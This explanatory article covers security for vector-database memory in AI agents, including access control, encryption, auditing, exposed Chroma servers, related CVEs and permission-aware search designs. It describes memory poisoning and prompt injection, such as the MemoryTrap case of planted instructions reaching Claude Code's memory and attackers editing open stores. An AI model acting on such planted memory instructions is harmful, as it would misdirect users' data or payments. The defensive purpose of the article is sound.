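# Access control, encryption and monitoring for vector-database memory in AI agents

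## How agents store memories as vectors, and what the three controls protect

A vector store, or vector database, finds records by similarity of meaning. It can return the five notes closest in meaning to a given sentence, whereas a conventional database handles requests such as "return the record of customer 4417". An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email or a calendar. Many agents use a vector store as memory, writing records in one session and retrieving them in later ones. Over months, the store fills with whatever users have told the agent, including confidential information.

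Operators protect databases with three long-established controls. Access control sets who may read or change which data. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. Audit monitoring logs who read or changed what, and checks the log for signs of misuse. An operator can apply all three to a vector store, but how much they protect it is less certain, because the server has to compare vectors to search and the agent itself writes the records it later acts on.

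### The path of one memory

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent that does office work, "Dana Osei does our books now, so the monthly invoices go to her." A language model reads the exchange and extracts a short note, "Send monthly invoices to Dana Osei, accountant", and the agent does not save the rest. Some agents skip the extraction and save the full messages.

An embedding model then converts the note into an embedding, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. The model computes these numbers so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. If an outside provider runs the model, the agent's software sends the note's text over the internet and gets the numbers back.

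The vector store saves the embedding with the text of the note and metadata that records the user, the date and the session. Where several customers share the system, the metadata also records the tenant, meaning the customer or organisation whose data the operator must keep separate from everyone else's. Permission rules depend on this metadata because nothing in the embedding's list of 1,000 numbers shows who owns it.

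Three weeks later the owner writes, "The June invoice is ready, please send it off." The agent's software embeds this request with the same embedding model and searches the store for the nearest records. It finds the note about Osei and copies the note's text into the prompt, which the language model reads before it answers. The embedding is not used after that. With both the request and the note in the prompt, the language model addresses the email to Osei.

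### Similarity, top-k search and the approximate index

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The length of a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result ranges from −1, when the vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

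Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the request about the June invoice has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, and the store holds three notes whose embeddings also have length 5.

| Stored note | Embedding | Sum of products | Similarity to the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly invoices go to Dana Osei | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Printer paper comes from Halden Ltd | (5, 0) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |
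| The owner prefers window seats | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 / 25 = 0 |

A top-k search returns the k stored vectors most similar to the query vector. With k = 2, the store returns the invoice note and the printer-paper note. The printer-paper note has little to do with the request, but the search still returns two results unless the application also sets a minimum score. A vector's length does not affect its cosine score, so an embedding of (8, 6) would also score 0.96. If the software scales all vectors to length 1, the squared distance between vectors a and b equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so ranking by distance or by cosine gives the same order.

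An exact search computes the query's similarity to every record. For a million records of 1,000 numbers each, that takes about a billion multiplications per query. Large stores therefore use an approximate index, a data structure that finds near neighbours quickly without comparing the query with every vector. A widely used one is the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, in which each vector is a node linked to some of the vectors near it. The bottom layer contains every node, and each layer above it contains fewer. A search starts in the top layer and moves from node to node until no neighbour is closer to the query, then drops down a layer and repeats. In the bottom layer, it explores a wider set of candidates and returns the nearest ones.

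When the agent saves a new memory, the index searches for the new node's neighbours and links the node to them. This search sometimes misses a record that an exact search would have found, but operators can improve accuracy by giving the index more memory or accepting slower queries. The links depend only on similarity, so if two tenants share one graph, a search for one tenant can pass through notes that belong to the other. Any permission rule has to be added on top of the graph, because the graph itself doesn't record who owns each note.

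### What changes when the agent does the writing

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses the same machinery to fetch passages from an outside collection, typically a staff handbook or a set of product manuals, and add them to the prompt. Somebody chose those documents, could check them before loading them, and knows when the loading ended.

Agent memory has no such checkpoint. The agent keeps writing to it for as long as people use the agent, often with nobody watching. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, has a screening tool for agent memory. Help Net Security's article on the tool, *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, describes anything in the store as "a privileged input the agent reads back later". An agent may also save its own answers, so a mistake in one answer can come back as a remembered fact in the next.

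Document collections differ from agent memory only in degree. NVIDIA reports that broad write access to retrieval stores is a serious weakness that its staff often see. If a user's email feeds the store, anyone who knows this can add text to it by emailing the user. This is difficult to prevent because the user wants the application to summarize the day's email.

Agents also act on the memories they retrieve. If someone planted a false note with a different address, the agent would send the firm's invoices to a stranger, and the database would record only ordinary reads and writes by an authorised account. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case, named MemoryTrap, that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a code repository and approved the agent's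 suggestion to install some missing packages. Malicious instructions then reached the agent's persistent memory and, through it, the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the model treats as highly trusted. They could affect the agent's behaviour across sessions, projects and reboots. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. MemoryTrap did not depend on a vector store, but a vector store is open to the same kind of attack wherever an agent treats retrieved text as guidance.

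*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs which data a program may reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. The usual database protections are forms of access control. They can keep the invoice note away from the wrong reader, but they don't control what the agent does after reading it.

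### Which attacker each control addresses

Access control has two parts. Authentication checks who is calling, using a password, key or token, and guards against strangers who find the server's address. Authorisation decides what a known caller may do, and guards against legitimate users or programs trying to reach someone else's data. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as analyst or administrator, and assigns those roles to users and programs. Row-level security is more fine-grained, using a database rule to decide which records each user may read or change.

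Agents complicate authorisation because they usually log in through a service account, which is a login for a program. If one agent serves forty employees through one service account, the database cannot distinguish between them and treats every query as coming from a single caller with the combined rights of all forty. The agent's software must then keep the employees' access separate by adding the right filter to each query or passing along the identity of the person asking.

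Encryption at rest protects data on disk from someone who bypasses the database using a stolen drive, a copied backup or a login to the underlying cloud storage. *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, from FINOS (the Fintech Open Source Foundation, which maintains shared guidance for financial firms), points out that without this encryption, embeddings of sensitive text may be exposed to anyone with access to the storage layer. Encryption in transit, normally through the TLS protocol, protects data from eavesdroppers on the network between the agent, the embedding service and the store. Neither form protects against a caller with a valid login, even a stolen one, because the server decrypts data for every query that access control allows.

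An audit log does not block access, but it helps deal with attackers whom the other controls have let in, such as an employee who misuses real permissions or a thief with a working key. After a breach, it can show which data the intruder read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists audit logs among the established controls that companies deploying agents can draw on, together with monitoring for anomalous behaviour and least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the permissions its task requires. For a vector store, each log entry has to identify the person behind the request and the records returned, as well as the caller. An entry such as "Agent service ran a top-5 search" omits both the person and the five records.

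Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* examines the controls in Biotrackr, a small working agent for personal health data that saves its conversations in Microsoft's Cosmos DB. Biotrackr uses Cosmos DB as a document database without vector search, so the example tests only the baseline. TLS encrypts the connections, and AES-256 encrypts the disk. The agent's identity can access only one database account, and a log records every read and write. However, the agent saves messages without scanning them for planted instructions, no alerts flag suspicious patterns in the log, and conversations never expire. All sessions also share a cache of tool results, which are keyed by date with no session identifier. In a version with several users, one person's data could therefore reach another, even though the database keeps their sessions in separate partitions. Velida accepts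 the shared cache because the project has a single user, but it would be unacceptable in a company with forty users.

### Where the text remains readable

Even with encryption at rest and in transit switched on, the invoice note exists in readable form at several points on its path.

| Place | What is readable there | What the usual controls do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding service | The note, and every later query | TLS protects the journey; the provider receives plain text |
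| Memory of the database server | Vectors, text and metadata during a search | Encryption at rest no longer applies; only access to the machine is restricted |
| Prompt | The text of each retrieved note | The database's permissions have no further effect |
| Logs and caches | Prompts, queries and retrieved text, if the software saves them | Protection depends on separate settings for each log and cache |

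The server's memory is the hardest of these to protect. The cosine formula uses the vectors' actual numbers, so an ordinary server has to decrypt the vectors before ranking them. Protecting data while a server computes on it, which engineers call encryption in use, requires special hardware or mathematics.

An agent that sends text to an embedding service or includes it in a prompt may have to trust an outside supplier with that text. FINOS's *Information Leaked To Hosted Model* warns that sensitive data sent to an outside language model may leak if the provider's controls are inadequate. An outside embedding service receives much the same text, so it poses much the same risk. FINOS also lists logs and caches as places where a vector-based system can leak data, and these are easier to fix but often overlooked.

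An attacker can often reconstruct a text, exactly or approximately, from its embedding (embedding inversion), so deleting the text and keeping only the embeddings would not solve the problem. An attacker also doesn't always need the stored vectors. FINOS gives the example of someone who embeds the sentence "Company A to acquire Company B" and searches the store with it. A very close match suggests that people inside the firm are discussing the deal. FINOS calls this membership inference, and a caller with an ordinary right to search may be able to do it even when every control works as designed.

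### What current guidance asks for

Published guidance covers these risks unevenly. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, recommends permission-aware stores with strict partitions between groups of users, validation of sources, classification of combined data, and detailed, immutable retrieval logs. It lists embedding inversion as a risk but does not include encryption among its remedies. The entry became LLM09 in the edition that OWASP (2026) released on August 3, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that its scope is unchanged. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced with OWASP, names AI memory among the technologies the entry covers and adds that attackers may infer things about other customers' documents even with authentication in place. OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic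 Applications, from December 2025, deals with models that act and carry memory between sessions, and includes Memory & Context Poisoning as entry ASI06. As Velida quotes it, ASI06 starts from encryption in transit and at rest with least-privilege access, then calls for scanning every write, isolating users' sessions, recording the source of each memory and expiring memories that nobody has verified. FINOS makes the most direct case for the three controls in *Vector-store access-control, encryption, and audit gaps*, a threat entry still marked as a development version. According to this entry, a store without role-based access control, encryption at rest or audit logging allows unauthorised retrieval, modification or undetected theft of embeddings. FINOS links the entry to controls for classifying data, encrypting it at rest and carrying source documents' permissions into retrieval, but to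 none for logging.

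## Chroma servers open to the internet, and permission checks that came too late

All of this guidance depends on the vector store checking who is calling. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 databases that anyone could reach over the internet running Chroma, an open-source vector store that developers often put behind chatbots. Its researchers used Chroma's ordinary command to list each database's collections, the named groups into which Chroma divides records, and then requested the contents. Of these databases, 406 (35%) returned data to the anonymous requests.

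The other 764 either refused the request or held nothing, and UpGuard doesn't give separate figures for the two. Empty databases may also lack a login, so the share open to anonymous access could be higher than 35%.

### What lay exposed

Most of the 406 open databases contained early experiments and little unique data. Some were clearly in heavier use, and the largest had 4,315 collections. Several held descriptions of hotels and rental apartments in and around India, which a chatbot would give to any visitor anyway. The most serious leak that UpGuard found exposed personal information from Canva Creators, a programme of the design company Canva.

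One open database closely resembled agent memory. It contained logs of customer-support chats and appeared to belong to a company that helps online shops rank in search results. The owner seems to have loaded the logs so that a chatbot could draw on past conversations when answering new questions. Any private detail a customer had typed into a chat could then reach a stranger through either the open database or the chatbot's answers.

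Anonymous callers could also change what an open database held. UpGuard built a demonstration in which an attacker adds misleading documents, deletes correct ones and replaces others with text that sends users to the attacker's pages. For an agent, this is the most direct form of memory poisoning. A stranger who wanted the invoices meant for Dana Osei could edit the agent's real note about them, without having to trick the agent into saving a false one.

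A scan of this kind misses every database on a private network, so it can't give the share of all Chroma databases that lack a login. It also can't establish whether anyone else had already read or altered the data, which only the owners' logs could show. UpGuard often had to guess from the contents who owned a database and what it was for, and its figures cover a single month.

Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, found open servers running Weaviate and Milvus as well as Chroma. It gives no counts, so we can't tell from its findings how common the problem is. The exposed data was more sensitive than most of what UpGuard saw, and included national ID numbers, patients' diagnoses and photographs, facial-recognition records linked to employees, and cloud access keys.

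One open vector store held a company's support tickets, and customers had pasted working passwords into some of them. Orca's researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms. Stored conversations are a likely place for such secrets, because people mention them in passing and the software saves the whole text. Searching by meaning also makes these secrets easier to find, since an intruder can search for text about passwords without knowing how anyone phrased it.

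Requiring a key does not help much if the key is public. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports on a scan in which the security company Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, which pass requests from applications to language models. Of these, 294 accepted the example administrator key. An operator who copies a sample configuration can make the same mistake with a vector store.

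### A check in the wrong place

A database can also have a login and fail to enforce it. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer published details of such a flaw in Chroma, CVE-2026-45829. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, traces it to the order of the steps Chroma's Python server took to handle a request.

When a client creates a collection, it can specify which embedding model the server should use and with what settings. The server should have first checked whether the client had permission to create a collection, but it did so only after downloading the named model from a public repository and loading it. Such a model can include code that runs when the model is loaded, so a stranger's code could already be running on the server by the time it refused the request.

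That program could access everything the server process could, including API keys, other secrets and all the data stored on disk. Encryption at rest would not normally have stopped it. From the outside, the attack looked like a failed request, so an operator who reviewed only successful reads and writes in the audit log would have missed it.

Tonglet identifies two faults: the server ran its permission check too late, and it trusted whatever model a client named. Moving the check to the start would block callers without a login, but the server would still trust models named by logged-in users. According to *CVE-2026-45833* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, a logged-in user with permission to update a collection can also run code on the server. An agent's service account may well have that permission, so anyone who stole the agent's key would have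 it too.

The Python server also failed to keep tenants' data separate. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), any logged-in user could read, change or delete the data of any tenant. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* describes a related flaw in which the older of Chroma's two programming interfaces passes empty values to the permission check instead of the tenant and database names. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2026) explains that even a carefully written permission rule would then have no tenant to check, and that the server looks up the collection by its identifier without filtering by tenant. Operators could not rely on Chroma's tenant setting to separate customers, because the server did not enforce it.

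### How many servers were at risk

HiddenLayer used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find exposed Chroma servers. Tonglet reports that 73% of them ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* restated this as roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments being affected, and Orca Security also describes 73% as running vulnerable versions.

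The 73% figure is better read as an upper limit. Since version 1.0.0, Chroma has also had a server written in Rust that does not have the flaw, and the standard start-up command and ready-made Docker images use it. Counting by version number doesn't distinguish the two servers, so the share of exposed servers that an attacker could take over may be far below 73%.

Red Hat makes the same distinction in its entry on the tenant flaw, noting that some of its products include a vulnerable version of the Chroma package but don't run the Python server by default. Operators therefore need to know which server program is running as well as which version is installed.

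### A flaw without a confirmed fix

An independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo told SecurityWeek that they had reported the flaw to Chroma in November 2025 and received no reply. HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma's security contact on February 17, 2026. It tried other addresses a week later and went through an industry group for sharing security information in March. On April 16 it tried all of these channels one last time, along with social media. It had still received no answer when it published on May 18.

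Sources disagree on whether a fix exists. Chroma released version 1.5.9 on May 5, 2026, after HiddenLayer had found 1.5.8 vulnerable.

| Source | Affected versions | Advice or status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenLayer, May 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.5.8 | No patch; use the Rust server or restrict network access |
| Orca Security | 1.0.0 to 1.5.8 | Upgrade to 1.5.9 or later, although the fix is unconfirmed |
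| GitLab, June 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | No solution available |
| OSV, June 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | No fixed version listed |

The evidence favours the entries that list 1.5.9 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) both do so, and both were published or updated after that version's release. Snyk, another security company, lists two critical and three high-severity flaws for 1.5.9, the same numbers as for 1.5.8. Orca advises users to upgrade but warns them to verify the patch. In October 2026, Chroma's page on PyPI, the index from which developers install Python packages, still showed 1.5.9 as the newest release.

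Operators should therefore treat every Python server from version 1.0.0 onwards as vulnerable, including 1.5.9. Orca knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote its account. GitLab's entry gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, partly because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user.

### Read-only access that could write files

Qdrant, another open-source vector store, had a flaw in a logging function. OSV's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) reports that a logged-in user with only read access could use the function to add text to arbitrary files on the server.

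Chroma's server checked permissions too late, whereas Qdrant's accepted a read-only key for an operation that could change files. An agent that only looks up company policies, for example, might hold a read-only key. Its operator could reasonably expect a thief with that key to be able to read the policies and do nothing else, but in the affected versions of Qdrant, the thief could also alter files outside the database's records. Permissions on records don't limit what a caller can do through the server's administrative functions unless the developers require separate permissions for those functions.

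This flaw already had a fix when it became public in February 2026. OSV lists versions from 1.9.3 up to, but not including, 1.16.0 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) lists 1.15.6 as the first safe version. Versions 1.16.0 and later are safe according to both. The flaw's severity score is 8.5, lower than the Chroma flaw's, because an attacker needs some existing access and the attack is harder to carry out.

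### What operators get by default

Orca traces many of the open servers to products designed for quick experiments on a developer's own machine. These products often ship with the login switched off, on the assumption that someone will enable it before the system goes live. Many people who build AI applications know machine learning better than server security and skip that step.

Chroma removed its built-in authentication in version 1.0.0, dated March 1, 2025, according to its migration log. The Python server still runs a permission check, as HiddenLayer's test shows, but operators have to supply the login system behind it or put a separate gateway in front of the server. Some published advice does not reflect this change. UpGuard quotes older Chroma instructions for enabling authentication manually, and Orca lists Chroma among the products that provide a login.

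Managed services are safer by default. Qdrant's documentation for its managed cloud describes TLS, encrypted storage volumes, and network rules that isolate each customer's cluster and restrict its outbound connections. Customers can also limit which IP addresses may connect. A company that uses Qdrant's Private Cloud runs it entirely on its own machines and is fully responsible for securing it.

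pgvector is a different kind of product, an extension that adds vector search to the established database PostgreSQL. It has no login system of its own and uses PostgreSQL's accounts and roles.

| Product | Login | Roles | TLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chroma server, 1.0.0 or later | None built in | Depend on the login the operator adds | Operator adds it, usually with a gateway |
| Qdrant managed cloud | API keys | Roles for cloud accounts; permissions can be set for each key | On |
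| PostgreSQL with pgvector | PostgreSQL accounts | Built into PostgreSQL | Supported, but off in PostgreSQL's default settings |

Milvus and Weaviate both support logins, according to Orca, but the open servers it found did not require one. An operator who installs either should send a request without a key to check that the server rejects it.

Older databases went through the same phase. In 2017, researchers and attackers found tens of thousands of MongoDB databases open to the internet, many with default settings that required no login. UpGuard notes that the developers of the search engine Elasticsearch once left out authentication because they considered it the web application's job. They changed their minds after frequent leaks. Chroma, by contrast, dropped its built-in login.

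### What ordinary controls would have prevented

Requiring a login would have kept UpGuard and Orca out of the databases they read. It is the easiest fix for an open server, as long as the operator replaces any example key. It would not have stopped attacks through the Chroma flaw, which took effect before the check, or the Qdrant flaw, which worked for callers with a valid read-only login. It also does not stop a thief who has a working administrator key, as in the Qdrant Cloud breach of late 2026, or control which records each user may read.

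Restricting network access would have done more. If a firewall accepts connections only from the agent's own server, strangers can't read an open database or send the request that triggers the Chroma flaw. Operators can also set this up without waiting for the vendor, which matters when a flaw stays unpatched for months. Limiting outbound connections would also help somewhat, since the Chroma attack relied on the server fetching a model from the internet. Network rules are weaker against an attacker who has already taken over the agent's server, because the database accepts connections from that machine.

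Patching would have fixed the Qdrant flaw, but Chroma's Python server had no confirmed patch, so its operators had to switch to the Rust server or block outside access.

TLS would have prevented none of these exposures, because an open database would still have sent its data, encrypted, to anyone who connected. TLS is still necessary once the database requires a login, because it keeps eavesdroppers from capturing the agent's key.

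Orca calls the exposures a solvable problem and finds no fundamental flaw in vector databases. That is right for the missing logins and Qdrant's permission error, which could occur in any database. The Chroma flaw is slightly unusual because conventional databases seldom download a model at a client's request. Vendors that offer this feature need to treat the model as untrusted code, even when the client has logged in.

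UpGuard and Orca also recommend removing personal data and passwords from text before it enters the store, so that a leak exposes less. For agent memory, the operator would have to build that filter into the step that saves each record.

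## Per-record permissions in similarity search: HoneyBee and PostgreSQL

After a caller logs in, the database must still decide which records that caller may read. A conventional database can do this quickly. If Alice asks for her customers, the server uses an index on the owner column to find her rows directly. A vector index only helps find records near the query, so the server needs another way to select the ones Alice may read.

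### What a permission rule does to a top-k search

Suppose 100 employees share a store of a million memories, and each may read 10,000 of them, or 1%. The simplest way to enforce these permissions is post-filtering, in which the server searches all the records and then removes those the employee may not read. If permission is unrelated to similarity, each of the ten nearest records has a 1% chance of being permitted. A top-10 search then returns 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 permitted records on average, and about 90% of searches (0.99¹⁰) return none.

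If a user may read 1% of the records, the server has to fetch 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 records to get ten permitted results on average. A little under half the time, it would still get fewer than ten. For a 95% chance of at least ten, it needs to fetch about 1,570. In general, the number of records to fetch grows with k/s, where k is the number of results wanted and s is the share of records that the user may read.

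The agent gets no error message when this goes wrong. If colleagues' notes about their own invoices are nearer to the request than the note about Dana Osei, a top-10 search won't return it. The agent answers without it and may send the invoice to whoever did the books before.

Permission and similarity are often related. People mostly ask about their own work, so the records nearest to a question are more likely than average to be ones they can read. If 40% of the nearby records are open to the user, the server needs to fetch only about 25 to find ten readable ones. The opposite happens when someone in sales asks about salaries and nearly all the closest notes belong to the personnel department. If only one nearby record in 1,000 is open to that person, the server has to fetch about 10,000 to find ten. An operator can't predict which of these cases a query will fall into from the overall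 share of readable records.

### Filtering first, or building separate indexes

Pre-filtering searches only the records the user is allowed to read. In the simplest version, the server looks up the user's 10,000 records and compares the query with each one. With 1,000 numbers per record, that takes about 10 million multiplications, against a billion for the whole store, and it always finds the closest permitted records. For a manager who is allowed to read half the store, it takes 500 million, and a graph search followed by a filter takes far less computation.

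Pre-filtering inside the graph is harder. If each node has 32 links and the user may read 1% of the records, a node has 0.32 permitted neighbours on average, so a search that visits only permitted nodes soon gets stuck. ACORN, an index designed for filtered search, gives each node a longer list of neighbours so that the permitted part of the graph stays connected. These lists can become very long when some users may read very few records.

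The operator can also build separate indexes. With one index per role, a search touches only records that the role may read, but the server must store a shared record once for every role that can read it. One index per tenant avoids this duplication if tenants share no records, but it does not restrict which records each user within a tenant may read.

| Design | What keeps forbidden records out of the results | Recall (share of the true nearest permitted records found) | Speed | Storage |
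| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-filtering on a shared index | A filter after the search | Poor for users with narrow permissions, unless the search fetches many more records | Fast for broad permissions, slow for narrow ones | One copy |
| Pre-filtering with exact comparison | A filter before the search | Complete | Fast for narrow permissions, slow for broad ones | One copy |
| One index per role | Sending each query only to the caller's roles | High | Fast, though a user with several roles needs several searches | Many copies if roles overlap |
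| One index per tenant | Sending each query only to the caller's tenant | High, until rules inside the tenant require a filter | Fast | One copy if tenants share nothing |

All four designs return only permitted records if developers implement them properly. They differ in the computing resources they use and, as a later attack on PostgreSQL shows, in what a caller can learn about the records the server withholds.

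### HoneyBee's overlapping partitions

*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between a single shared index and one index per role. The HoneyBee system divides the records into partitions, each with its own index. The partitions may overlap, so the server stores some records more than once.

The administrator sets two limits. The first, α, caps storage relative to a single copy of the data, and α = 1.4 allows 40% extra. The second, ε, is the lowest acceptable average recall. For a set of documents D, HoneyBee then looks for partitions π₁, π₂, … that minimise the average search time over all users, subject to

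(|π₁| + |π₂| + …) / |D| ≤ α  and  average recall ≥ ε.

HoneyBee uses roles rather than individual users because companies usually have tens or hundreds of roles but may have tens of thousands of users, and roles change less often than the people who hold them. Roles suit memory that teams share. Private memories, which only one person may read, would need a separate role for each person. They also don't overlap, so giving each person a separate index duplicates nothing and leaves little for HoneyBee to optimise.

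To compare possible layouts, Zhong and colleagues estimate the time to search one partition as

time = log|π| × (a × ef + b),

where ef is the number of candidates that the HNSW search keeps, and a and b are constants measured on the machine. They estimate recall as ef × s / k while ef is small, with a curve that levels off as ef grows. With k = 10 and s = 0.01, for example, keeping 300 candidates gives an estimated recall of 0.3.

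In the two formulas, halving a partition of a million records lowers the logarithm by only about 5%, while doubling the share of records that the user may read halves the number of candidates the search needs. The savings therefore come mostly from creating partitions in which most records are open to the people who search them, and much less from making partitions smaller.

Finding the best layout is intractable for large stores, so HoneyBee builds one step by step. It starts with all the records in one partition and repeatedly moves a role out of the largest one, choosing the role whose move saves the most search time per unit of added storage. Suppose the store holds 100,000 notes. The accounts department may read 12,000 of them, including 8,000 that other roles also need. Moving accounts out creates a partition of 12,000 notes and shrinks the old one to 96,000. Storage rises by 8%, and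 an accounts search needs 10 candidates instead of about 83 to return ten results.

HoneyBee stops when it reaches the storage limit or when no further move helps. It then builds a table of which partitions each user's queries should go to. Most partitions still serve several roles, so the server filters the results after each search. The partitions reduce the work of filtering, but the filter is still the security check.

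The recall limit is an average over users, so a few people with narrow permissions could get poor results even when the store as a whole meets its target. The model also averages over partitions. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who may read 90% of a partition of 2,000 documents and 0.5% of another that holds 100,000. They average the two shares to about 45% and conclude that a narrow search is enough. But the large partition holds 500 of this user's 2,300 readable documents, and a search there that keeps 22 candidates would find an average of only 0.1 documents that the user may read. In their experiments, they guard against such errors by measuring the actual recall and adjusting the search width.

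### How much HoneyBee gained

Zhong and colleagues ran HoneyBee on PostgreSQL with pgvector and compared it with PostgreSQL's row-level security, which in their setup filters the results after a search of one shared index. They used a million Wikipedia paragraphs and two standard sets of image vectors, one of a million and one of ten million. They simulated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles in patterns that resemble company structures. Each search returned ten results, with average recall held at 0.95.

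| Permission pattern | Average share a user may read | Storage with one index per role | HoneyBee compared with row-level security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× storage |
| Random permissions | 5.4% | 3.8× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× storage |
| Job functions grouped into roles, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | More than twice as fast with about 3× storage |
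| The same, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | Small gain with about 3× storage |

HoneyBee helps most when permissions follow a hierarchy and each user can access only a small share of the records. It helps less when permissions are random, because there are no natural groups of records to separate. It also helps less when users can read much of the data, because row-level security on one shared index can then be about as fast as an index per role.

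Building an index for every combination of roles made searches less than twice as fast as building one per role, and needed up to 408 times the storage of a single index. Since HoneyBee keeps all its indexes in RAM, few operators could justify that much memory.

The paper's largest speedup, 13.5× with 1.24× storage, is for searches that return 100 results under the hierarchical pattern. For these searches, post-filtering must keep more than 3,000 candidates, close to the simple formula's estimate of 100 / 0.036 ≈ 2,800. An agent usually puts far fewer than 100 memories into a prompt, so the sixfold speedup for ten results is a more useful guide.

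Even this figure depends on how the test paired queries with users. Zhong and colleagues drew both at random, so simulated users were no more likely to ask about records they could read than about forbidden ones. They acknowledge that their recall model leaves out any correlation between users' permissions and their queries. Post-filtering would probably do better with real employees, who ask mostly about their own work, and HoneyBee's advantage would shrink.

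HoneyBee also works with other indexes. When it used ACORN in each partition that needed a filter, it was about 3.5 times as fast as a single ACORN index and used 1.2 times the storage.

Agents write new memories continually, and the server has to insert each one into every partition that needs it. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of adding and deleting roles, but not of a steady flow of new records. When they deleted up to six roles, searches stayed about as fast as after a complete rebuild. Adding a few roles also had little effect on speed, but searches became slower as more were added. The researchers leave open how an operator should decide when to rebuild.

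### Finer blocks, and when a shared index is better

HoneyBee keeps all of a role's records in one partition and searches each partition independently. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) argues that both choices are inefficient. Its method first sorts the records into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them, so notes that only accounts may read go in a different block from notes that both accounts and management may read.

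The method, VEDA, then regroups the blocks in two ways. It can copy the notes shared by accounts and management into the accounts block. This takes extra storage, but the enlarged block is still "pure" for the accounts role, meaning that accounts is allowed to read everything in it. VEDA can also merge two blocks without using more storage, but the merged index may be "impure", meaning that it contains records some of its users are not allowed to read. VEDA copies until the storage budget runs out, then merges.

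Han and colleagues measure the extra search work caused by impurity with an inflation factor, which is the number of records in an index divided by the number that the role may read, rounded up. If a role may read 1% of an index, the factor is 100 and the search must keep 100 times as many candidates.

VEDA often avoids this wider search. It searches the pure indexes first and notes the distance to the tenth-best result so far. It then searches each impure index at normal width. If the tenth-nearest record there, permitted or not, is at least that far away, any records the search has not reached are very probably even farther, and VEDA stops searching that index. Otherwise, it widens the search.

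In tests on three datasets of about 200,000 to 2 million vectors, with queries spread evenly over the roles, VEDA answered 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. EffVEDA, a version that is quicker to build, answered 8.5 to 32.6 times as fast. Most of the benefit came from a small amount of extra storage, whereas an index for every role would have needed 5.3 to 15.1 times the space of one copy.

These speedups can't simply be multiplied by HoneyBee's because the two papers chose their queries differently. By default, Han and colleagues drew every query from records that the role was allowed to read, whereas Zhong and colleagues paired queries and users at random. The reported times for HoneyBee to plan its partitions also differ widely. Zhong and colleagues report that planning typically took less than a minute for ten million vectors and 100 roles. Han and colleagues report that EffVEDA planned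 in two to four seconds, more than 2,000 times as fast as HoneyBee on average, so HoneyBee must have taken over an hour in at least some of their runs. Their permissions had 757 distinct combinations of roles, which may explain part of the gap.

Han and colleagues find that partitioning suits selective queries, where the user is allowed to read only a small part of the data. When a user's permissions cover a large part, they find a single shared index with post-filtering more efficient. HoneyBee's results are consistent with this, since its advantage had nearly disappeared when users could read 28.5% of the records on average. The point where one approach overtakes the other depends on the data, the hardware and the number of results, so an operator would have to measure it.

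Very small groups of vectors don't need a graph index. On the researchers' machine, comparing the query with every vector was faster than an HNSW search for groups of fewer than about 2,600 to 3,000 vectors. One person's private memories may well stay below that size. The server can then look up that person's records and compare the query with each one, which gives complete recall without reading anyone else's records.

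### What a relational database already provides

pgvector stores embeddings in an ordinary column of a PostgreSQL table, so row-level security and GRANT, the command that gives a role access to a table, both apply to them without extra work. A row-level policy for private memories can be very short:

```
ALTER TABLE memories ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_memories ON memories
  USING (owner = current_user);
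```

After this, a similarity search returns only rows whose owner matches the current database user, even if the agent's developer forgets to add a filter. The same policy stops a user from saving a memory under someone else's name. The policy works only if the agent's query runs under the identity of the person asking. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and, by default, the table's owner, so an agent should not log in as either.

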